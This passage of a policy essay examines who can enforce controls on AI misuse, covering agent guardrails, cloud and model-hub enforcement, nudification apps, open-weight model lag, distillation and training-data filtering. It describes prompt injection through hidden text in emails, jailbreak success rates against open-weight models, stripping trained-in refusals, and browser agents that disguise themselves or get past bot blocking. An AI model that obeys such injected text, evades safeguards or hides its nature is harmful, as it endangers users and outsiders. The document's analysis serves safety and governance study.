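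The sample code also has limits. One example blocks any conversation whose opening message contains "hack", "exploit" or "malware". If the shop copied it unchanged, the filter would block a customer who mentions living in Hackney, but allow a request for every customer's address if it used none of those words. Another example asks a second model to label the agent's final response "SAFE" or "UNSAFE". That check runs after the agent has finished, so it can replace the response but can't recall an email the agent has already sent. These are teaching examples, and LangChain recommends combining several controls, but a small business may well copy only one.

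OpenClaw has looser defaults. According to OpenClaw, sandboxing is off by default, and commands run without prompts on the machine that hosts the agent. A company would want a stricter setup and would have to configure it explicitly, although OpenClaw supplies commands for checking it. The default makes some sense because OpenClaw is meant to be a personal assistant with one trusted operator. It advises people who don't trust one another to use separate installations with separate passwords. The default would suit the bicycle shop poorly, since the shop has eight employees and receives emails from strangers all day.

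The router OpenRouter gives organisations more controls. An administrator can set spending limits, restrict models and providers, block or remove personal information, and screen for prompt injection by matching known patterns of text. But OpenRouter says a new guardrail "enforces nothing until it is assigned" to a person or an API key. To cover everyone, an administrator can use the workspace's default guardrail instead. Account-wide privacy and provider settings always apply, and when rules conflict, the stricter one applies. These controls help an organisation control its own staff, and its administrators choose the rules and can relax them. OpenRouter's screening for child sexual abuse material, by contrast, covers all traffic.

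One of OpenRouter's privacy settings can weaken another company's safety control. Some model services keep prompts and answers solely to prevent abuse. A customer that requires zero data retention can choose whether to allow or exclude these services. If any applicable rule excludes them, OpenRouter does too, because it treats exclusion as the stricter option. This protects privacy more strictly but sends the customer's traffic to services that keep less evidence of misuse.

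### A division of duties

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has tried to set out who should do what in its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), which lists 243 control objectives across 18 areas. The matrix distinguishes five roles: the model provider, the cloud provider, the "orchestrated service provider" that supplies the platform linking models together, the application provider, and the customer that uses the result.

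The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance on security boundaries for agents differs by type of provider. In *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026), it asks the platform to enforce rules while agents run, by blocking work that breaks them, recording violations and raising alerts. It asks application providers to filter prompts and limit the rate of requests. For model providers, it focuses on isolating training systems and preventing tampering with the weights.

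This supports the view that control over agents' actions belongs near the platform and the application. Yet much of the guidance, such as filtering inputs and validating outputs, is the same for every role. This overlap is useful if each company does its part, but it also lets each company assume that another has done the work. The scheme also assumes that the platform is a service with an operator who can see alerts. The maintainers of a free framework usually see none, because the software runs on the deployer's machines.

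### What the makers of 30 agents disclose

Staufer and colleagues offer the broadest evidence on whether application builders are taking up these duties. They began with 95 candidates and kept 30 that could work with little supervision and required no programming skills. These criteria excluded developer frameworks such as LangChain but included platforms where businesses build their own agents. The final list had 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms.

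The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, such as its tools, approval steps and safety tests, for a total of 1,350. They used only public information, up to the end of 2025, and did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded at all, and they gave substantive comments on just four agents.

Eight of the 45 fields covered safety and evaluation, for a total of 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries. The share missing was highest for enterprise platforms, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one.

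Nine of the 30 agents had no documented guardrails. Another nine, mostly browser agents and tools for programmers, had a documented sandbox or similar isolation. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms had documented guardrails that customers could set up, but no documented sandboxing. Twelve of the 30 agents either gave users no way to monitor usage or only notified them when they reached a limit. Only four had a published safety report on the agent itself rather than its underlying model, and all four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which also provide models.

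The enterprise platforms, which tend to leave guardrails to their customers, also disclosed the least about safety. This casts some doubt on the view that application builders will take over the controls. However, a blank field doesn't prove that a control is missing, since a company may keep its defences private or show them to customers during a sale.

Almost all the agents ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The exceptions came mainly from Chinese developers with their own models. So most of the agents still had a large provider's controls underneath them, which their makers had added to but not replaced. Staufer and colleagues warn that this dependence creates single points of failure, since a fault in one model's safety training could affect many products at once. It also means gaps in the agents' own guardrails would matter more if their makers switched to open-weight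 models without filters.

### Who would pay for the controls

The maintainers of free software have little power over the people who use it. They have no customer accounts to suspend, because anyone can download the program and run it. If they add a mandatory check, users can delete it or keep using an old version. They may also have no money for monitoring. A copy of OpenClaw's security policy describes the project as "a labor of love" with no budget to pay people who report security flaws.

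Safer defaults would be much less work for the maintainers than monitoring. If OpenClaw turned its sandbox on by default, careless users would get some protection without learning what a sandbox is, but a dishonest user would turn it off. Safer defaults can therefore prevent many accidents but very little deliberate misuse, whatever legal duties open-source developers turn out to have.

The best reply to the money problem is that other firms will pay for the controls. A company that gives an agent access to its email and databases has good reason to want permissions and logs. Some vendors already build or sell tools to meet this demand. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, an addition to OpenClaw that restricts which files and outside servers the agent can reach. When the agent tries to contact a server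 that isn't on the approved list, NemoClaw intercepts the request and an operator decides whether to allow it.

This is a vendor's page, so it is better evidence that companies expect demand than that the product works. The starting list also includes the messaging service Telegram and the code-sharing site GitHub, and an agent with an account on either could use it to send out a stolen customer list. But NemoClaw partly answers the objection, because the maintainers of a free harness don't have to pay for every control themselves if a larger company finds it worthwhile to supply some.

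But buyers mostly demand protection against harm to themselves. The bicycle shop will pay something to avoid losing its customer list, having its orders deleted or getting a huge bill because an agent ran all night. It has less reason to pay to protect people it will never deal with, and a fraudster has no reason to pay to protect the victims.

The index by Staufer and colleagues shows this imbalance. Enterprise platforms mostly treated safety as a matter of compliance and data security, which corporate customers ask about. Twenty-five of the 30 agents documented at least one compliance standard, and 20 documented a way for the user to pause or stop the agent. Protections for outsiders were much weaker. Twenty-one agents had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or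 local connection, and the company behind the agent Browser Use advertised its ability to get past systems that block bots. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically so that websites could verify their source.

Buyers and outsiders do share some interests. If the shop's agent leaks the customer list, the customers suffer, but the shop also loses their trust and may face a fine, so the same controls protect both. Commercial demand for controls protects outsiders to the extent that their losses also hurt the buyer. Courts or regulators could extend that protection by making deployers pay for more of the damage.

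Holding honest deployers liable would not restrain the fraudster writing to Dana. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This rule would cover a company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers, but it would be very hard to apply to a fraudster who runs one at home.

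## The view that clouds, model hubs and payment firms will enforce controls

A fraudster who runs a model at home is beyond its maker's reach but still depends on other companies. They have to get the model file from somewhere. The largest models need chips that few people own, so most users rent them. Anyone selling a service also needs a website or an app store listing, and a way to take payment. Some people therefore expect enforcement to move to whichever of these suppliers developers find hardest to replace.

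A supplier in that position has real power over its customers, but to enforce controls it has to know which of them are misusing a model and be willing to lose their business.

### Four jobs for cloud companies

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, make the case for companies that rent out computing power, which they call compute providers. Governments already give other private companies this sort of work. Airlines check who their passengers are and refuse to board some of them, while banks keep records of transfers and act against suspicious ones. Heim and colleagues propose four similar roles for compute providers:

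1. *Securer.* The provider protects its customers' models from theft, using guards and locks as well as firewalls.
2. *Record-keeper.* It keeps a record of who used which machines, and how much.
3. *Verifier.* It confirms who the customer is and checks that the work matches what the customer declared.
4. *Enforcer.* It slows down or cuts off a customer who breaks the rules.

A cloud provider can verify some things from its billing and usage data, without opening a customer's files. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and is busy 40% of the time, the total is about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, so the provider can tell that this customer may have crossed the threshold.

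Heim and colleagues rate record-keeping and closing accounts as highly feasible, since compute providers already do both. They think providers could probably also verify identities and recognise very large training runs. But a provider can't currently check which data went into a model, or block one particular model, without looking at the customer's code or data. Confidential computing, a set of techniques for proving facts about a computation while keeping its contents secret, might eventually make this possible.

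The proposal targets customers whose work costs tens of millions of dollars or more. This spares individuals and small firms a lot of surveillance, but it also misses most people who misuse models. A scam operation may need only a few chips, and its bill looks like any other small business's.

Large customers could also escape controls by splitting their work among several providers or moving it to a country with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues acknowledge both risks and call for common reporting standards and international adoption. Their main case study was a 2023 executive order that directed the government to make cloud companies identify foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

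### What model hubs take down

A model hub is a website where people upload AI models for others to download. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) studied how three hubs decide what to host: Hugging Face, which had more than 300,000 model repositories by August 2023; GitHub, a general site for sharing code; and Civitai, which specialises in image generators.

In 2022, Hugging Face had to make one of its first hard decisions, about a model called GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, had trained an open model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He let the resulting bot post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded the model to Hugging Face. Three days later the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and turned off in-browser testing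 and one-click deployment. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case, and its staff eventually blocked the model completely.

Hubs generally prefer milder steps like those Delangue first suggested. They can require an account, leave a model out of search results, or switch off the demonstration. These deter casually curious people, but anyone who can download a file and follow instructions will get past most of them.

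By August 2023 Hugging Face's long list of restricted content included sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and proxies designed mainly to get around another service's restrictions. So the company had committed, at least on paper, to removing some of the tools that developers would use to route around a model provider.

Applying such rules to models is harder than applying them to pictures or posts. A hub often can't see what data a model was trained on, and the same model may be useful for both research and harassment. Hubs can also require users to accept a licence and share contact details before downloading a model. Some of these licences forbid passing off realistic fake images of people as genuine, but a hub can't monitor what users do with a model after they download it.

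### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) is a broader survey of controls that can operate while people are using a model. It covers twenty mechanisms, of which six monitor use, seven verify claims about a model or its use, and seven restrict what a system or customer can do. Ansari rated the readiness of each on a four-point scale.

| Rating | Meaning | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
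| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 | Counting the tokens in each request |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two or three years of further work | 2 | Running a model in sealed hardware that can prove which software it is running |
| Requires R&D | Key parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 | A mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
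| Speculative | Nobody has put it into production | 1 | Measuring the energy that each request uses |

"Currently deployable" means only that the technology is in commercial use, often for billing or managing capacity. It does not imply that a regulator could rely on the technology against someone determined to cheat.

Ansari therefore also rated the mechanisms against four kinds of adversary (a model's developer, its deployer, its user, and someone who fine-tunes it), each at three levels of capability. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms were adequate against the least capable users, six against moderately capable ones and three against the most capable. For deployers, the corresponding numbers were nine, two and zero. Against a deployer with the resources of a state, seventeen mechanisms were inadequate and three gave partial protection. The main reason is that a state can run models on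 its own machines, away from the platforms where these controls operate.

A small developer with an open-weight model can do that too. Ansari's ratings cover models served by major commercial providers, with local use treated as a gap in coverage. The nine adequate ratings against the least capable deployers therefore apply only if those deployers stay on a commercial platform.

The survey is more favourable to cloud companies when customers stay. Ansari compared four ways of governing AI and judged that ten of the mechanisms would be primary tools for clouds and other marketplaces, compared with seven for a national regulator, five for an international agreement and one for industry self-regulation. A cloud company can meter, filter or refuse any request that passes through its service. Google's cloud, for example, adds its own check for suspected child sexual abuse material on images that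 customers send to Anthropic's models. For certain advanced models, it also keeps prompts and responses for 60 days.

All these ratings depend heavily on one person's judgement. A second rater assessed the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, Ansari reports a score of 0.74 with partial credit for near misses, which falls to 0.53 without it. With so few mechanisms, one changed rating would move the higher score by about 0.13. No second rater checked the ratings of how well mechanisms hold up against adversaries, or the comparison of the four ways of governing. Ansari gathered the evidence about what companies offer by searching their documentation for keywords, and did not read all of it in full.

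The result for state-level deployers is probably safer than the rest, because it depends less on fine judgement.

### Nudification apps

Nudification apps use AI to turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexual images without their consent. They are a useful test of this view because Apple, Google and several model hubs already had rules against this use, so a lack of rules was rarely the reason enforcement failed.

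Many of the apps use models that nobody can withdraw. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counted more than 200 nudification services built on open-source models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on 4chan, reports that older face-swapping programs took considerable skill to use, but newer image generators have made the process much easier. A model's licence can forbid this use, but the people who run these services can ignore it.

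The maker of a hosted model has more control, if it chooses to use it. In early January 2026, users of the social network X were creating sexualised images of women and children with Grok, its built-in chatbot. X responded by apparently limiting Grok's ability to make images in reply to posts from non-paying users. *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026) noted that paying subscribers could still use the tools.

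On January 9, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X had dealt with its policy violations, according to Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* (2026). AppleWorld.Today's *Apple and Google's app stores continue to host dozens of 'nudify' apps* (2026) reported that Apple threatened to remove Grok but didn't. Grok was still in both stores on December 3, when Sherman, a campaign director at the women's rights group UltraViolet, criticised the two companies in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (2026).

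Both companies were more willing to act against smaller apps. On January 27, Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) announced that the group's research arm, the Tech Transparency Project, had found 55 nudification apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. AppleWorld.Today reported that Apple said it had removed 28 of them, but Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI 'nudify' apps* (2026) gave the number as 24. Google suspended several apps.

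The researchers published a second report on April 15. Searching the stores for words such as "nudify" still led to these apps, and both companies ran advertisements for similar ones, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer 'Nudify' Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). "Nudify" apps had reached 483 million downloads, according to the headline of Ticong's *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as 'Nudify' Apps Hit 483M Downloads* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reported that this time Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. Thirty-one of the apps the researchers identified had age ratings that made them available to minors.

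On July 16, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent cease-and-desist letters about eight apps in Apple's store and five in Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026). Apple had removed several apps by July 18 (Pal, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, 2026). None of these removals relied on the EU's ban on nudification apps, which did not apply until December. That month, Sherman cited a Wired investigation that found a network of more than 400 apps for making such images.

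These counts don't give a rate of displacement. An app found in April might have been new, or the researchers might have missed it in January. Wired's 400 apps could be used for this purpose, which may be a broader category than apps that advertise it. But the removals in January, April and July all came after an outsider complained about particular apps. Apple and Google could evidently remove an app within days once they had its name, but they were much worse at finding such apps themselves.

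Money may explain some of this, since Apple and Google take a share of what customers spend in their stores. Sherman cites a Tech Transparency Project estimate that the two companies together made $3.9 billion from nudification apps. But Sherman counts Grok as one of these apps, and many people pay for Grok for other reasons, so the figure is probably a poor measure of what the companies earn from nudification itself.

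Grok's survival also suggests that an app store has less power over a popular app than over an obscure one. Removing X would deprive its users of a whole social network because of one feature. Apple's threat may still have made X more careful, but outsiders can't easily measure that influence.

**Hosting and sign-in.** Many nudification services are websites, so they don't need an app store. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit by the publication Indicator of 85 such sites. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. The three companies were therefore well placed to disrupt most of these sites, but were still providing services to them at the time of the audit.

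MrDeepFakes, a site for fake pornography with more than 650,000 users, closed on May 6, 2025. The site said that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service, and that it had also lost data and couldn't continue. This is the clearest case of a single supplier bringing down a large service, but the provider's identity is unknown, and it may have left for reasons other than enforcing a rule.

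GitHub's experience shows how hard it is to remove a model once people have copies. In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, a program that produced fake nude images of women, withdrew it after an outcry. Other people reconstructed the model and put it on GitHub, which soon removed those versions. Gorwa and Veale found several copies still available there in autumn 2023.

Civitai began in late 2022 with almost no moderation. In mid-2023 it banned sexual images of real people and began checking new images automatically. But human reviewers checked images from a model of a real person only if the uploader had labelled the model that way, which someone planning abuse was unlikely to do. Some users responded by downloading models in case Civitai deleted them. In 2024 Civitai introduced Vault, a storage feature that let users keep models after they were removed from the site.

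*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* says that Visa and Mastercard let sellers of these services make money. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites an estimate by Indicator that the business was worth more than $36 million, so cutting off card payments could seriously damage it. Some sellers could move to cryptocurrency, but they would probably lose customers who don't want the trouble of using it.

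Payment companies changed what the model hub Civitai would host. Civitai had kept hosting AI models of real people through nearly two years of critical press coverage. It lost its card processor in May 2025, according to the news site 404 Media, and banned those models the same month, describing the ban as a condition for talks with new payment partners. But in July, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, another hub, where users had reuploaded them.

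### How much an infrastructure company should judge

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has long argued that companies providing basic internet services should not police what people say or do through them. One reason is that these companies can see so little of that activity. A payment processor sees a merchant's name and payment amounts, and a company that rents out a server may see only that the machine is busy, so neither can easily tell a nudification service from an ordinary photo editor.

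These companies also have crude tools. Suppose a photo-editing site has 50,000 honest users and one hidden feature for making sexual images. The site's owner can delete the feature, but the company hosting the site may have to choose between leaving it all up and taking it all down. Hubs have more options. In 2021, GitHub removed code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email software. Security researchers, who use such code to test defences, protested, and GitHub settled on a narrower policy aimed at cases where attackers were using its own servers to deliver malicious software.

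Gorwa and Veale describe two removals that show what can go wrong even at a hub. In one, GitHub took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, in October 2020 after a complaint from the American recording industry. It restored the program after an outcry and legal advice that the complaint was mistaken, then set up a $1 million fund to help other developers contest such demands. A smaller company might well have left the program offline.

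In the other case, Hugging Face removed a model in 2023 that apparently produced recordings of Xi Jinping singing. Its staff pointed to the licence of an underlying project, which prohibited religious and political uses. Hugging Face later said that the rights holder had requested the removal, but it is unclear whether Chinese officials were behind the request. Either way, Hugging Face used a licence rule to remove what would be considered legitimate satire in many countries.

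These mistakes do more harm when a supplier is hard to replace, which is also what makes it an effective enforcer. A developer can try another hub if a small one rejects it, but may have to close if every card network refuses it. The objection is strongest for payment networks and hosting companies, and weaker for app stores, which review whole products and already have detailed rules. Even privacy groups have asked for more enforcement by app stores. In May, the Electronic Privacy Information Center joined a coalition of 55 organisations that urged state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google over nudification apps (EPIC, 2026).

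The best reply to the objection is that two of the roles Heim and colleagues propose don't require a company to judge content. A cloud company can confirm a customer's identity and record which machines they rented. If a victim later reports a nudification site, investigators can use the record to find out who ran it, and a court can decide whether that person broke the law. Ansari makes the same point about linking requests to verified accounts, which lets a regulator follow up a case without asking the provider which uses are worrying.

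This answers the worry about amateur censorship well, but it has drawbacks. Records help only if somebody investigates, and operators can hide behind a shell company or rent servers abroad. Because a nudification site needs so little computing power, a cloud company would also have to check far smaller customers than Heim and colleagues had in mind, including a student who rents one chip for an afternoon. Payment records would cover some people whom cloud records miss, since someone who runs a model at home still has to receive money to sell the images, but they would not identify someone who shares the images for free.

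## The view that many controls will be lost

Someone who downloads a model, runs it at home and gives away its output has no account for a provider to close and no payments for a bank to trace. The most pessimistic observers expect this to become the usual situation for anyone who wants to misuse a capability more than a few months old.

People who expect many controls to be lost start from the fact that anyone can copy a model's weights and run the copy without the maker's help or knowledge. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the maker can't take those copies back. By March 2023 people were sharing the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had meant only for approved researchers. People who hold the weights can also usually remove the refusals that the maker trained into the model. Open-weight models reach the level of the best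 hosted models after some months, so on this view a control that only hosted providers apply delays access to a capability but doesn't prevent it.

People already reuse open-weight models on a huge scale. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and its users were increasingly making altered versions as well as running the originals, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Many alterations are harmless, such as adapting a model to another language. But some have already removed the original makers' controls on harmful uses. Bengio and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

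### Which trained-in controls survive

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, has tested how much protection comes with a downloaded model. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), its staff downloaded an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai and ran it on their own cloud servers without adding filters. They compared it with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as the public gets them, with filters. The filters gave the American models an extra layer of protection, but this is the right comparison here because a developer who moves from a hosted model to a downloaded one loses that layer.

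GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 plainly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting past refusals. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) step by step, with no malicious purpose stated. Each of these tasks could run for up to 300 turns. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested the model with its trained-in refusals in place.

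Later tests of other models found similar gaps. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so the size of that contrast deserves some caution, though the direction agrees with the government tests.

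CAISI's hijacking tests were more encouraging for honest deployers. Its staff hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to try to hijack an agent, like the white text in the message to the bicycle parts shop. For each kind of task they picked the most effective of 31 public attacks, and none of these worked on GLM-5.2. The model gave way sooner than the American ones when CAISI tailored its attacks, but the shop would still get useful protection from it and have no reason to remove it. Trained-in controls are therefore likely to survive where they protect the person running the model, but are much less secure where they protect other people from that person.

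### How far behind the open models are

*Open-weight models*, published in October 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, gives the newest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models. For general ability, Epoch AI found in May that the lag had averaged four months since January. That gap in ability was about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

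Other estimates differ slightly. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests may well measure the lag more accurately.

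A lag measured in months can conceal a large difference in what the models can do. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits by itself. In July, Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model that CAISI and AISI had tested for hacking, yet it took full control of the target program in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. AISI warned that month that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the recent leap.

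Z.ai soon made up much of the difference. It announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. It then released the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

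GLM-5.3 is probably not as capable as Mythos Preview. If it trails the leading models by six to seven months, then at its August announcement it matched those from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A weaker model is still enough for an attacker if it can break into the target.

### What the delay prevents

Suppose a hosted provider blocks every attacker from a new capability, and an equally good open-weight model arrives six and a half months later, in the middle of Epoch AI's range. If the attackers would otherwise do the same amount of damage every month, the provider's control prevents 54% of the damage in the first year (6.5 ÷ 12) and 11% over five years (6.5 ÷ 60).

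These figures overstate the control's effect because no provider blocks everyone, but they also understate it because each new hosted model starts a new delay. A provider that keeps its controls will therefore always be holding back the most recent capabilities, which defenders understand least, while older capabilities accumulate outside its control.

The damage also depends on what attackers could already do without the model. Kapoor and colleagues call the risk a model adds beyond that its marginal risk. In early 2024, they looked at seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and cyberattacks, and found that most studies had not measured it clearly. The case for marginal risk in hacking is much stronger now that a downloadable model can build exploits by itself. An open model may add very little for a fraudster who only needs to write a polite email.

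### Distillation

Open-weight models may catch up so quickly partly because of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Its model gains some of the stronger model's ability without the developer having to rediscover how to produce it. Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

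*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, June 2026) reported one firm's allegation that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from American models. Z.ai did not respond. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026).

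Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

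This disagreement affects how much a hosted provider can do about the lag. If distillation is the main cause, identity checks and account monitoring could lengthen the lag by stopping competitors from collecting answers. Those controls would gain only a little time if Chinese developers would have made most of the same progress alone. Nobody outside the companies can easily tell how much of the progress came from distillation, because a finished model doesn't include a record of where its training data came from.

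The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised the possibility that distillation explains Kimi K3's weaker hacking results. A distilled model would plausibly be weakest in the most heavily guarded subjects, because its developer can't train on answers that the stronger model's filters have blocked. That would be an unexpected benefit of provider filters, although GLM-5.3's progress a month later suggests that a developer can get past this limit by training specifically for security work.

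### The largest models still need rented servers

The argument for lost controls is weakest for the biggest models, which few people can run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to Tunguz, a technology investor. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes of memory. An H200, a data-centre chip, holds 141 gigabytes, so loading the model would take 20 of them. Storing the parameters less precisely could halve that number, but the model would still need far more memory than a home computer has.

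Most users of such a model will therefore rent machines, so there will be a customer account and a bill. Some will use companies that specialise in hosting open models. Kapoor and colleagues note that these companies know which models they are running, so a model's developer could arrange some monitoring with them.

But the host may be a criminal. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe predicts a "dark economy" of people who run open-weight models on servers and sell access to attackers, as others already sell malware and stolen passwords. The cloud company would see one ordinary-looking customer, and the attackers would not have to rent servers themselves. Cost is no obstacle either. AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated corporate network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude models of similar ability.

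Models with a given level of capability are also getting smaller. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. If that pattern holds, the need for rented servers adds a few months to the delay for any particular capability. Gomes adds that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models on ordinary hardware without a cloud company.

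### Whether restricting open weights would help

A government could try to lengthen these delays by restricting the release of weights or slowing the developers who release them. An article in Just Security argues that the US should take "direct action to degrade China's AI developers", partly because CAISI keeps finding weak safeguards in their models. One DeepSeek model complied with every CAISI request for help with hacking and online scams.

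Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions may move the risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. Most countries can't train their own leading models, and many have few of the chips needed to run them. If these countries lose access to open weights and get no supervised alternative, Gomes expects them to rely more on foreign clouds, use unofficial channels, or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. The risky uses would continue, and authorities would see less of what people were doing with AI.

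Gomes's main evidence comes from restrictions on chips. American prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025 in violation of export controls. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

Both examples show that people get around restrictions, but not what share of people do. A smuggling case doesn't show how many buyers gave up, and an employee who secretly uses a chatbot to write a report isn't an attacker looking for a weaker safeguard. The argument is persuasive for ordinary users, who have a legitimate need and will find another way to meet it, but less certain for attackers, some of whom would be put off by the extra cost and trouble. A restriction in one country would also do little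 while developers in another keep publishing model weights.

Gomes would prefer to leave the weights open and build controls into the hardware, using chips that can prove what software they are running and limit large jobs without that proof. This would restore a control after the model's maker has lost one, but the millions of chips already in use would keep working without it, as Gomes acknowledges in discussing "legacy hardware". Governments would also have to agree on who may inspect the proofs.

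### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can also try to build a more durable control into the weights by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. A model trained to refuse questions about dangerous viruses still contains the answers, and someone who removes its refusals can get them. Removing the refusals reveals much less if the model was never trained on the relevant material.

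O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filter used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents, then a classifier to judge them. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models trained on filtered data for up to 10,000 more steps, on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

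The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. This is the best evidence so far that a safety control can stay with a downloaded model against its user's wishes.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They found that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents did less damage to knowledge they wanted to keep. Filtering also worked better on larger models. In the largest ones they tested, it slowed learning of the filtered subject as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. Those models were still tiny by current standards, so the trend may not continue up to models the size of Kimi K3.

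O'Brien and colleagues found in their own tests that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. An agent that can search the web and read scientific papers may therefore recover much of what the filter removed. Filtering is strongest where the knowledge is hard to find and takes skill to assemble.

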